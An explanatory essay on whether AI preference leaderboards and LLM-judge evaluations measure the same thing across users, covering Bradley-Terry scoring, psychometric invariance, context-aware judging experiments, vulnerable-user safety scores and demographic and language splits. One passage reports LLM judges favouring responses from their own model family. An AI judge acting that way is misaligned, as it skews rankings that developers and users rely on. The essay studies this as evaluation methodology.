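# Testing whether AI preference evaluations measure the same thing across user contexts

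## How preference votes become a ranking

In a preference evaluation, a judge, who may be a person or a language model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns many thousands of these picks into one score per AI model, and public leaderboards rank chatbots by these scores. Psychometrics, the statistics of educational and psychological testing, has long had methods for checking whether a score means the same thing in different groups of people. Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to AI evaluation.

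*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example query "Is coffee good for you?" A response about antioxidants and mental alertness suits a healthy adult, but it leaves out what matters most for a user with hypertension, who would be better served by a response that starts with blood pressure. Suppose model A tends to write the first kind of response and model B the second. Which model ranks higher then depends on who votes, or on whom the voters have in mind, so a leaderboard score may not mean the same thing for both users.

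A judge who sees only the query cannot know which user sent it, and has to guess or ignore the matter. Malaviya and colleagues therefore call the judging task ill-posed. The problem is common in benchmarks. The same researchers drew 3,580 queries from five benchmark datasets and had three language models classify whether each query needed more context before anyone could answer it. All three classified 1,881 of the queries, a little over half, as needing more. This count is rough because it relies on the models' classifications, but in a sample of 154 of these queries, human annotators rated about 76% of the clarifying questions the models generated as important.

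### Pairwise comparison and its judges

In pairwise comparison, a judge chooses between two responses instead of scoring them. People can often say which of two responses is better even when they can't say whether one deserves seven or eight out of ten. But a vote doesn't measure absolute quality, because a judge who thinks both responses are bad still picks one or calls a tie.

The largest public example is Arena, a website where anyone can type a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count towards the ranking, and the voters include AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes.

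Researchers who want more control recruit their own judges. Malaviya and colleagues hired theirs through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. For each example, three judges saw a query and two responses in random order. Each judge chose the response they preferred or declared a tie, and wrote a justification. The majority vote determined the result.

Malaviya and colleagues also used LLM judges, which have become common because they are cheaper and faster than people. An LLM judge receives the query, the two responses and an instruction to choose between them. Five LLMs judged each pair of models, and no model judged a pair that included itself, because language models tend to prefer their own responses.

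That precaution deals with only part of the problem. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) list further biases. LLM judges favour responses that appear in a particular position, are long, or come from a model by the judge's own developer. They estimated the last effect on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. Their figure implies that GPT-4 would pick the response from its own model family about 60% of the time when two responses are otherwise equal. They report no confidence interval, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Whatever the size, their general point is that collecting more votes from the same judges shrinks the error bars without reducing the bias.

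### From votes to scores

Raw win rates make a poor ranking, since a model that has met only weak opponents will look strong. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for the opposition. It gives every AI model i a score s_i and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. The odds that i beats j are exp(s_i − s_j), so odds multiply along a chain of opponents. If A beats B 60% of the time (odds of 1.5) and B beats C 60% of the time, then A should beat C with odds of 2.25, or about 69%, even if no judge has compared A with C. A leaderboard can therefore rank hundreds of models when most pairs have rarely or never been compared, as long as some chain of comparisons connects any two models.

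*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts that Ernst Zermelo worked out the model for chess in the late 1920s, and that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Its predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them, and the analyst has to set the zero by convention. This is harmless within one leaderboard, but two leaderboards fitted to different groups of users have no common zero until something links their scales.

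Leaderboards usually print the scores in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400))

A gap of 100 points therefore corresponds to a 64% win rate. One unit of s in the Bradley-Terry formula equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. Arena describes its own rescaling as purely cosmetic. In November 2026 the leading model on Arena's text leaderboard scored 1,527, seven points above the runner-up. By the formula, it should win about 51% of its contests against the runner-up and about 55% against the fifteenth-place model, which scored 1,493.

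When Arena launched in May 2023, it used the chess procedure, which adjusts two ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That makes sense for players who improve. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December blog post by the research group then running the site, explains that Arena switched to the current method because most AI models stay fixed after release and the group could fit the full record of votes at once. The ranking hardly moved, but the confidence intervals became more accurate. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

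The same post contains an early example of the problem that opened this section. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a rating of 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap that corresponds to a 57% win rate for the March version. LMSYS gave three possible explanations: users might really prefer the older version, the older version had never been compared with the newest models, or the voters and their prompts had changed between the two periods. The group put the March version back on the site and collected about 1,000 new votes, in which it still did well. This counts against a change in voters and prompts as the whole explanation, but LMSYS needed the new votes to learn that because the ratings alone could not distinguish between the three explanations.

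Hamilton and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model can be derived from the property that, once the schedule of contests is fixed, a competitor's total number of wins contains everything the data can tell us about its score. Which votes it won makes no difference. In the coffee query, healthy voters might prefer model A's response 70% of the time, while voters with hypertension prefer B's 80% of the time. If 90% of voters are healthy, A wins 65% of the pooled votes and ranks about 108 points above B. If only half are healthy, the same responses give A 45% of the votes and put it about 35 points below B.

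A single score per model is a strong simplification even within one population. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that it cannot represent cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They also note that n competitors have n(n − 1)/2 separate win probabilities, all of which Bradley-Terry derives from n − 1 free parameters. For Arena's 427 models, that is 90,951 probabilities from 426 parameters.

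Analysts can add terms to the formula for influences they have recorded. Arena does this for style, with terms for a response's length and its use of headers, bold text and lists, so that formatting affects a model's score less. LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, has published ranking software that handles such terms in general. The formula could also include a term for the user's health or expertise, but someone would have to record that context along with the vote.

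### What the score is supposed to measure

Arena presents its text leaderboard as showing which model is best at everyday chat, but the votes are only evidence of that quality. School test scores are evidence in the same way. When a pupil gets 31 of 40 arithmetic questions right, the teacher uses the score to judge how good the pupil is at arithmetic. Psychometricians call arithmetic ability the construct, meaning the unobserved quality that the score is meant to measure. The statistical model of the test represents it as a latent variable, which the analyst infers from the pattern of answers.

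Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, draw the line between scoring and measuring at this point. Anyone can attach numbers to performances. The numbers measure something only if there is a defensible account of how the construct produces them, as there is for the height of the mercury in a thermometer. The simplest such account for a school test is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

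P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

This is the Bradley-Terry curve again, with a pupil facing a question where before one AI model faced another.

Suppose one of the arithmetic questions depends on knowing how baseball is scored. Two pupils with equal ability will do differently on it if only one has ever watched a game. The question lacks measurement invariance, which requires that things equal on the construct get the same distribution of scores in every group or context. For a preference evaluation, the construct might be helpfulness, and the contexts might be the healthy coffee drinker and the one with hypertension.

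### Who is being measured

A school test has an obvious cast, and a preference vote does not. The literature assigns the parts in two ways.

Katoch and colleagues treat the AI model as an examinee with a latent ability, the prompt as a test item with a difficulty, and the judge as a rater who may be strict or lenient, much as in an essay exam. They aim to estimate the model's ability in a way that does not depend on which prompts and judges were used.

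The other assignment treats the judges as the respondents and the AI models as the items they choose between. It goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 to measure attitudes and preferences by asking people to choose between things two at a time. Truong and Koyejo describe Arena as an implementation of exactly this procedure. The analyst estimates where each AI model stands in the judges' preferences.

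| Part | School test | AI models as examinees | Judges as respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the answers | Pupil | AI model | Judge |
| Item | Question | Prompt | AI model, shown in pairs |
| Marks the answers | Teacher | Judge | No one; the choice is the datum |
| Latent variable | Arithmetic ability | Quality of the AI model | Standing of each AI model with the judges |
| Where user context enters | Group of pupils | Conditions of marking | Group of judges |

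The respondent version has a neat derivation from the Rasch model, one of the routes that Hamilton and colleagues collect. Let a judge have a general leniency t, and let the odds that this judge approves of a response from model i be exp(t + s_i). Consider only the occasions on which the judge approves of one response and rejects the other. The odds that the approved response came from i and not from j are

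exp(t + s_i) / exp(t + s_j) = exp(s_i − s_j)

The leniency cancels, leaving the Bradley-Terry model. A judge who is generous or harsh to everything therefore doesn't distort a ranking built from pairwise choices, although the same judge would distort a table of marks out of ten. The ranking is distorted when s_i − s_j differs between judges, as it does for the two coffee drinkers. Fang and colleagues mention extensions of the model that allow for this variation, and say that much of the statistical theory for them is still missing.

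An analyst can treat either the AI models or the judges as the test-takers, and the choice affects what can be tested. Psychometric tests of invariance compare answers to shared items across groups. If the AI models are the test-takers, there are at most a few hundred of them, and they share hardly any items. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a dataset of 128,287 items from arena-style contests among 53 models, almost no prompt recurs across pairs of models. Treating the judges as the test-takers makes the AI models the items, and the same few dozen models recur across thousands of voters.

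Whether an analyst treats the models as examinees or the voters as respondents also affects what counts as a fault. Suppose model A falls below model B when the voters have hypertension. An analyst who treats A as an examinee will ask whether the prompt or the marking was unfair, since A's ability should not depend on who marks the paper. An analyst who treats the voters as respondents will ask whether A is an item that works differently in the two groups, as the baseball question did, or whether the groups want different things from an answer about coffee.

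## What happens when judges are told about the user

An evaluator who wants to account for the coffee drinker's hypertension can tell the judge about it, tell the AI models, or tell both. If the evaluator tells only the judge, the models' general answers about coffee stay the same, but the judge can favour whichever one mentions blood pressure. If the evaluator tells the models, they write new responses, and the ranking may change because one model uses the information better than the other. Only the first comparison isolates the judging, because the judge reads the same two responses with and without the context. The main experiment on this question includes both comparisons, and their results differ.

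### An experiment with three settings

Malaviya and colleagues took 2,500 of their 3,580 queries from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) and the rest from four smaller datasets. GPT-4o labelled the ways each query left room for interpretation, and a query could get several labels. About 76% were open-ended, like a request to summarise recent work on mRNA. Another 19% were subjective, and 18% lacked essential information, like a question about the best team in an unnamed league. Only 2% had more than one possible meaning. The judge is therefore much more likely to lack knowledge of what kind of answer would suit the user than of what the question means.

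For the 1,881 queries that all three screening models flagged as needing context, the researchers wrote the context as follow-up questions with invented answers. Language models proposed up to ten questions per query, each with a set of possible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" with yes or no. The researchers kept only the questions that three models all marked as important, about nine per query. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question so that the answers were consistent with each other. Some questions concern the user's expertise, age or location, and others concern how long the response should be or whether it should use bullet points, so the context includes instructions for the response as well as facts about the user.

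The study compared three pairs of models that ranked next to each other on Arena's leaderboard in 2024, using three settings. In the first, neither the models nor the judge received the user's context. In the second, only the judge received it. In the third, both the models and the judge did. The study did not test a setting where only the models received the context.

Human judges rated 100 examples for each model pair in each setting, with three ratings per example, for a total of 2,700 ratings. The LLM judges covered all the queries. The table shows the percentage of examples each model won by majority vote, excluding examples without a majority.

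| Models (first v second) | Who knew the context | Human judges: first / second / tie | Human examples | LLM judges: first / second / tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o v Gemini-1.5-Flash | No one | 40.2 / 48.8 / 11.0 | 82 | 39.1 / 53.0 / 7.9 |
| | Judge only | 40.9 / 50.5 / 8.6 | 93 | 53.7 / 46.0 / 0.3 |
| | Judge and models | 52.7 / 33.0 / 14.3 | 91 | 68.1 / 31.8 / 0.2 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet v Llama-3.1-405B | No one | 58.8 / 37.5 / 3.8 | 80 | 47.4 / 47.1 / 5.6 |
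| | Judge only | 45.9 / 36.5 / 17.6 | 85 | 44.9 / 54.6 / 0.6 |
| | Judge and models | 55.6 / 24.4 / 20.0 | 90 | 75.3 / 24.5 / 0.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B v Jamba-1.5-Large | No one | 38.8 / 54.1 / 7.1 | 85 | 55.2 / 39.2 / 5.7 |
| | Judge only | 36.7 / 50.0 / 13.3 | 90 | 46.7 / 52.9 / 0.4 |
| | Judge and models | 49.4 / 34.5 / 16.1 | 87 | 63.9 / 35.9 / 0.2 |

### What the win rates can support

When only the judge knew the context, the LLM judges changed their favourite in all three pairs. Claude and Llama had been nearly tied, but in the other two pairs the original favourites had led by 14 and 16 points. The human judges kept the same favourite in every pair.

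Human judges did reverse their ranking of two pairs of models, in favour of GPT-4o and Gemma, but only when the models had also written their responses for the context. The judges were then reading different responses, and GPT-4o and Gemma may be better than their opponents at using information about a user. That could explain the reversals even if people's way of judging stayed the same. Malaviya and colleagues illustrate a flipped ranking with GPT-4o overtaking Gemini-1.5-Flash between the first setting and the third, but both the context given to the judge and the responses changed between those settings.

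Once the models knew the context too, the LLM judges went back to preferring Claude and Gemma. Without the middle setting, the experiment would have missed two of these judges' three reversals. One possible reason for the reversals is that a model that doesn't know the context can satisfy it only by luck, which favours long answers that cover many cases, but the experiment did not test this.

The human figures are noisy. If one model wins a share p_A of n examples and the other wins p_B, the standard error of the lead is

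SE(p_A − p_B) = √[(p_A + p_B − (p_A − p_B)²) / n]

Without context, Gemini won 40 of 82 examples and GPT-4o won 33. Gemini's lead is 8.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 10.4, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 12 points behind to 29 points ahead. The margins of error for the other comparisons by human judges are between 17 and 21 points. Only three of the nine leads among human judges exceed their margin of error, two of them barely.

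If the settings are treated as independent samples, the margin of error on a shift between two settings is about 28 points. The two human reversals were shifts of 28 and 30 points, so they barely exceed it. In the judge-only setting, the human shifts were 12 points or less, while the LLM judges' leads shifted by 10 to 22 points. In each pair, however, the confidence interval for the human shift includes the LLM judges' shift, so the data don't establish that people are steadier than LLM judges. Reducing the margin of error on a shift to 10 points would take about 700 examples per setting.

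The LLM judges' results don't have this problem. They cover close to 1,881 queries, so the margin of error on each lead is about 4.5 points, and the choice of queries can't easily explain the reversals. But the judges' instructions changed along with the information they received, and that could explain some of the change. In the first setting, the researchers asked the LLM judges only which response was better. In the other two, they told the judges to check every follow-up answer and choose the response that incorporated more of the constraints. Human judges also had to mark which constraints each response met before they gave an overall preference.

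GPT-4o and Claude-3.5-Sonnet helped write the contexts in which they later competed. When everyone knew the context, GPT-4o won 68% of the LLM judges' verdicts and Claude-3.5-Sonnet won 75%. Some of that advantage may come from familiarity with the contexts' phrasing.

### Ties, agreement and reasons

LLM judges declared fewer ties when given context, while human judges declared more. LLM judges declared ties in 6% to 8% of the examples without context and in less than 1% with it. Human ties rose to between 14% and 20% when everyone knew the context. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people have little reason to prefer one response when both suit the user, while LLM judges count constraints and so pick a winner based on small differences.

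Newer LLM judges still declare ties less often than human annotators do. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators compared 175 pairs of dialogues and judged which system a given user would find more satisfying. They answered "about the same" in 22% of their ratings. Two LLM judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, did so for 0.6% and 7.4% of the pairs.

Agreement between judges rose with context. The measure here is the share of votes that match the majority verdict on each example.

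| Who knew the context | Agreement among human judges | Agreement among LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 66–71% | 64–73% |
| Judge only | 71–75% | 75–81% |
| Judge and models | 74–76% | 75–76% |

All of the LLM judges' increases were statistically significant, but the only significant human increase was the one for Claude and Llama in the third setting. Part of the LLM judges' gain is mechanical, because judges who stop using one of three options will agree more often even if they choose at random.

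The human percentages make agreement seem higher than it was. Together with the win rates, they imply that all three people agreed on only 18 to 30 of every 100 examples without context, and on 34 to 37 when everyone had it. Three people voting at random would all agree on about 15 if one vote in six were a tie. Agreement was higher, between 77% and 83%, on examples where one response met more of the constraints than the other.

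Even complete knowledge of the user would not bring agreement close to 100%, because people don't always make the same choice twice. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) chose the response they personally would prefer to receive, so each judge was also the user. A small sample of ten judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

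Context also changed the reasons that judges gave. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the written justifications by whether they were about surface features, such as style, length and tone, or content, such as relevance and correctness. The share about surface features fell by 5 to 7 percentage points when judges had context. The instructions again make it hard to tell whether this is an improvement, because the researchers had asked the informed LLM judges to say which parts of the context the better response had incorporated. A judge who follows that request will write about content regardless of what drove the choice.

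The judge-only setting can also show whom a model's default answers suit. The researchers had Gemini-1.5-Pro rate GPT-4o's default responses for different imagined users. Ratings were higher for users who had Western cultural backgrounds, had higher incomes, or were young or middle-aged. Human ratings correlated with the LLM ratings at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for economic situation, so the finding about income is weak. When GPT-4o wrote a separate response for each kind of user, it still served some much better than others, with the largest disparities in length, level of detail, gender and age group.

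### Safety scores for vulnerable users

Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe for Whom?*, scored the safety of advice on a scale from 1 to 7 instead of asking which response was better. In one example, a user asks how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to eat fewer calories than one burns is fine for a healthy 27-year-old runner but dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

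The researchers used 48 questions on health and personal finance, modelled on Reddit posts, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. High vulnerability meant several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3, acting as the judge, scored each answer once without a profile and again with profiles of particular users. It considered how likely harm was, how severe it would be and how well the answer guarded against it. The models that answered the questions never saw the profiles, so only the judge's information changed.

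| Domain and model | Judge without profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health: GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Health: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Health: Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Finance: GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Finance: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Finance: Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |

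When judges saw the profile of a highly vulnerable user, all three models' scores fell by about two points, from about 5 (safe) to about 3 (somewhat unsafe). The models' order did not change, with GPT-5 first or tied for first in every column and Claude Sonnet 4 last. The gap between the best and worst models was smaller than the effect of the profile, at no more than half a point.

A leaderboard built from pairwise votes could easily fail to show a drop like this. A drop that all the models share cancels out of s_i − s_j, just as a judge's general leniency does. Using the judge without profiles would work nearly as well for finding which of the three models gives the safest advice, but it would badly mislead a developer who wants to know whether any of them is safe enough for vulnerable users.

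The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Kempermann and colleagues warn that the exact numbers depend on the judge, its instructions and the scale. The informed judge's instructions also allowed it to score a point lower for highly vulnerable users and a point higher for users with strong resources. This could explain part of the two-point drop and much of the rise for low-vulnerability users.

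No panel of human experts checked the scores. The researchers refined the judge's instructions by reading its reasoning on trial examples, and they recommend expert validation before anyone makes firm safety claims about particular models. They argue that the consistent pattern across three models and two domains is preliminary evidence that the judge is reliable. This is weak support, because the same judge produced all six results with the same instructions, so any consistent error in its scoring would affect all of them.

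In a second study, the researchers also gave the models information about the user. Real users often mention something about themselves, so the researchers added one, three or five facts from the user's profile, such as income or debts, to the question. They chose the facts using two rankings of 14 kinds of fact. Ten professionals per theme ranked the kinds by their importance for safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one.

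For highly vulnerable users, the informed judge's score rose from about 3 to almost 4 once the models knew more about the user. That judge knew the full profile throughout, so the rise suggests that the models' advice improved. Scores from the judges with and without the profile still differed by about a point. The choice of ranking used to supply the facts made no significant difference, since the two rankings largely agreed. Their top five facts overlapped by an average of 4.5 for health and 3.75 for finance.

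What people say they would disclose may differ from what they type, and a conversation over several turns could bring out more. Still, an evaluator can't assume that users will tell the model everything that is relevant to their safety.

### Results with newer models

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects with models from late 2025. It compared models on short Python programming problems, using LLM judges that took the perspective of one of four imaginary users. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the judges preferred GPT-5.1 to the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

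| Prompt | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark prompt | 3 | 1 | 8 | 91 |
| Neutral paraphrase | 6 | 2 | 10 | 93 |
| Prompt rewritten for the user | 77 | 55 | 43 | 58 |

In the first row, only the judge is told about the user, and GPT-5.1 goes from losing almost every comparison to winning almost every one. The researchers' reading of the responses suggests this is because GPT-5.1 tended to give concise solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its code at length, like a tutor. In the last row, the model is also told about the user, and GPT-5.1 wins most of the comparisons for beginners, so it could evidently write for a beginner but did not do so by default.

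The same pattern appeared when GPT-5.1 was compared with the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner rose from 9% with the original prompts to 94% with the rewritten ones. The effect was much weaker between two sizes of the Qwen3 model. The larger one won 54% of comparisons for the beginner with either prompt, and its win rate for the advanced developer rose from 38% to 54%.

These results go further than those of Malaviya and colleagues, but they depend heavily on the user descriptions. The researchers wrote the four personas themselves, including what each user liked in a response and how much weight each quality should get. A judge who is told that a user wants patient explanations has nearly been told which response to prefer. A response that passed the benchmark's tests beat one that failed them, so the user's preferences decided only the remaining cases. Every judge was also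 given a persona, so the study compares judgments for different users but doesn't compare judging with and without user information.

Itzhak and colleagues checked the LLM judges against six graduate students, who agreed with them 89% of the time on the original prompts. That check covered 32 comparisons, selected from cases where at least two LLM judges already agreed, and left out the match between GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B. Agreement was low on the rewritten prompts, and the researchers call that result inconclusive. The human ratings therefore give some support for the effect of informing the judge, but very little for the effect of informing the model.

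Invented personas may exaggerate how much users differ. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 1,000 test cases drawn from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant. Each comes with a coarse profile of the real user, including age bracket, device type, region, education and how often the user had liked or disliked earlier responses. The paper also tests its LLM judge, with and without these profiles, against the preferences of human annotators. However, real users are hard to consult after the fact, and the annotators did not see the profiles. Their votes can therefore show whether a judge matches people's preferences in general, but not whether it matches a particular user's preferences.

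A model that learns about the user can lose votes because it applies the information where it shouldn't, even if the judge uses the same standard as before. *PairPref* (2026) pairs a situation in which a known user preference should guide the answer with one in which it should not. Eight models applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee is at a counter that has none, and the model advised the user to skip the available coffee and go to another shop later.

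### Judges that barely move, and judges that move in opposite directions

Other work on safety suggests that LLM judges can be hard to shift. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested how well 13 judges could tell whether a user's request was safe. When a request used slang or mentioned events that the judge was unlikely to know, a short explanation raised the judges' average F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06, or about 10%. Explanations that belonged to other requests did little harm. But when given a different definition of unsafe, the judges mostly kept to the standards they had learned in training.

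A user profile can give the judge a missing fact, and it can also require a different standard. In the anorexia case, the judge has to know about the user's condition and treat ordinary dieting advice as dangerous. Alloula and colleagues cite *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, by In, Kim and colleagues, as evidence that common safety judges often rate unsafe content as safe when they have to judge it for a specific user.

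This seems to conflict with the two-point drop that Kempermann and colleagues found, but the setups differ a good deal. Kempermann's judge was a reasoning model with long instructions to analyse the profile step by step, while Alloula's judges gave a verdict of safe or unsafe under a general policy. No one has run both kinds of judge on the same profiles and responses, so the instructions and the models are equally plausible explanations.

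LLM judges can also react to context that has no bearing on an answer's quality. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had judges rate the factual accuracy of an answer with and without seeing replies to the same question attributed to other people. The answer was identical both times, as it is when only the judge is told about the user. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the other replies were all correct and lower ratings when they were all wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed.

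A change in an answer's score caused by the other replies is an error, because those replies don't affect the answer's accuracy. A change caused by reading about a user's hypertension may be what the evaluator wants. Both changes look the same in the scores, and averaging over several judges can hide them when the judges' scores move in opposite directions. Guerra and colleagues recommend publishing each judge's results separately, along with exactly what that judge saw.

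## How rankings differ between groups of users

A judge who reads a user's profile has to imagine what that user would want. Evaluators can avoid this by collecting votes from different kinds of people and fitting a ranking for each group. Researchers have compared groups by age, ethnicity, politics, language and country, and have also ranked models for individual voters. They mostly report large differences. But two groups that judge by the same standards can still produce different rankings if one cast too few votes or if they asked the models different things.

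### Age, ethnicity and politics

The recruitment site Prolific runs a leaderboard called HUMAINE that records who is voting. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK to compare 28 models. They sorted participants by country and then by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, which produced 22 strata, such as Americans aged 55 and over or British Labour supporters. One person could take part in several strata. Each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

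Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, they picked a winner or declared a tie on each of five questions: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and which model was better overall.

Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model to include ties and to let scores vary between groups. For a judge comparing models i and j,

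η = (θ_i − θ_j) + (u_i − u_j)/√3

P(i wins) = e^η / Z,  P(tie) = ν / Z,  P(j wins) = e^(−η) / Z,  where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν

Here θ is a model's overall score and u is the sum of its adjustments for the judge's age, ethnicity and politics. The parameter ν sets how often people declare ties. For two equal models, ties occur 10% of the time when ν is 0.22 and 65% of the time when ν is 3.7. The statistical model is hierarchical, so it estimates how much each kind of group varies and pulls the adjustments towards zero where the evidence for a difference is weak. This reduces the chance that noise in a small group will look like a preference.

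Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did better with older people.

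Some of this movement must be sampling error, especially lower in the ranking, where many models were too close to separate statistically. The figures for ethnicity and politics give a rough idea of how much. Those strata had about as many comparisons as the age strata, so if noise explained the age differences, all three figures should be about the same. The check isn't exact, because the hierarchical model removes more noise where it detects less variation, but it suggests that the age groups probably do differ.

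Because participants chose their own topics, it is harder to tell whether the groups judge answers differently or ask about different things. Suppose everyone prefers model A on 70% of coding questions and 40% of health questions. If young people ask about coding 80% of the time and health the rest, while older people do the opposite, A wins 64% of the young people's votes and 46% of the older people's. The ranking reverses between the age groups even though both have the same preferences on each topic. An LLM sorted HUMAINE's conversations into 41 subject areas, of which health was the most common at 13%, followed by sport, technology and cooking. But the ranking model adjusts only for age, ethnicity and politics, not for subject area, and Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control how complex the tasks were.

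Older participants also chose ties more often on some questions. Ties on the overall question rose from 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those 55 and over. On task performance they rose from 32% to 39%, while rates on communication style were similar across age groups. The formula uses the same ν for all ages on each question, so some of the older participants' extra ties may show up as smaller gaps between models.

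On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties, compared with 10% on the overall question. Petrova and colleagues suggest the models may be about equally safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely give people a reason to judge safety. The second explanation seems at least as likely, given how many people talked about sport or cooking. Either way, there is little data for comparing safety rankings between groups. At a 65% tie rate, 2,000 comparisons contain about 700 decisive ones, which is fewer than two for each of the 378 pairs of models.

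### Languages on Arena

Arena's public vote data doesn't include voters' age or politics. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) points out that the only group label available is the language of the prompt. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) used this label to analyse 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties among 52 models, in 116 languages. They argue that the global ranking averages over groups with different preferences.

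Part of the paper's case is that many votes cancel out, because one voter prefers model A to model B and another prefers B to A. The paper reports that 72% of decisive votes cancel this way in its introduction, and nearly two-thirds in its abstract. But like-minded voters would also produce the 72% figure if A gave the better answer to 64% of prompts and everyone recognised the better answer. In 100 votes, the 36 for B would cancel 36 of the 64 for A, for a total of 72. A 64% win rate corresponds to a gap of 100 rating points, so heavy cancellation is normal among closely matched models.

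Other work on Arena data also suggests that a model's average quality accounts for only a small part of the result of each comparison. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), differences between the models' averages explain 9% of the variance in judged scores.

When models were ranked separately for each language family, each of the top five models moved by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok-4, third in the global ranking, came last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic, Hausa and Somali. Even among the 15 most-used languages, a model could rank near the top in one and far down in another.

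Moondra and colleagues also report that splitting the votes by language increased the spread of scores by about two orders of magnitude, which they take as evidence that people who share a language agree with each other. The global ranking runs from 867 to 1,144, a spread of 277 points. A spread a hundred times larger would be 27,700 points. Even by the paper's own conversion, that means voters would prefer the best model to the worst at odds of about 10^30 to one, and no group of voters is that consistent.

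Small groups can produce such numbers by accident. If a model wins both of the votes it appears in, raising its score always improves the fit, so the estimate grows until the software stops. Moondra and colleagues fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes, but linking 52 models into one ranking takes at least 51 comparisons. They acknowledge part of this problem with an example from Italian creative writing. Voters preferred a Llama 4 model to GPT-4.1 Mini, and o3 to an Amazon model. The fitted ranking orders all four, even though no vote compared a model from one pair with a model from the other.

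Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the global ranking with a small set of rankings. They count a vote as covered if at least one ranking in the set gave the winner at least a 65% chance of winning. Five rankings cover over 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covers 21%. They conclude that most users belong to one of five clusters of preferences.

The test is too easy to support that conclusion. Any ranking with wide gaps between the models, paired with the same ranking upside down, would cover every vote, because one of the two would have confidently predicted whichever model won. The pair would still contain no information about the voters. The five rankings chosen by one of the paper's methods come from Thai prompts, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic coding and Romanian domain knowledge, and each can count as covering an English speaker's vote. The researchers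 also measured the fit on the same votes they had used to build the rankings. A fairer test would choose a ranking for each voter in advance, based on their language and task, and then predict votes not used in the fitting.

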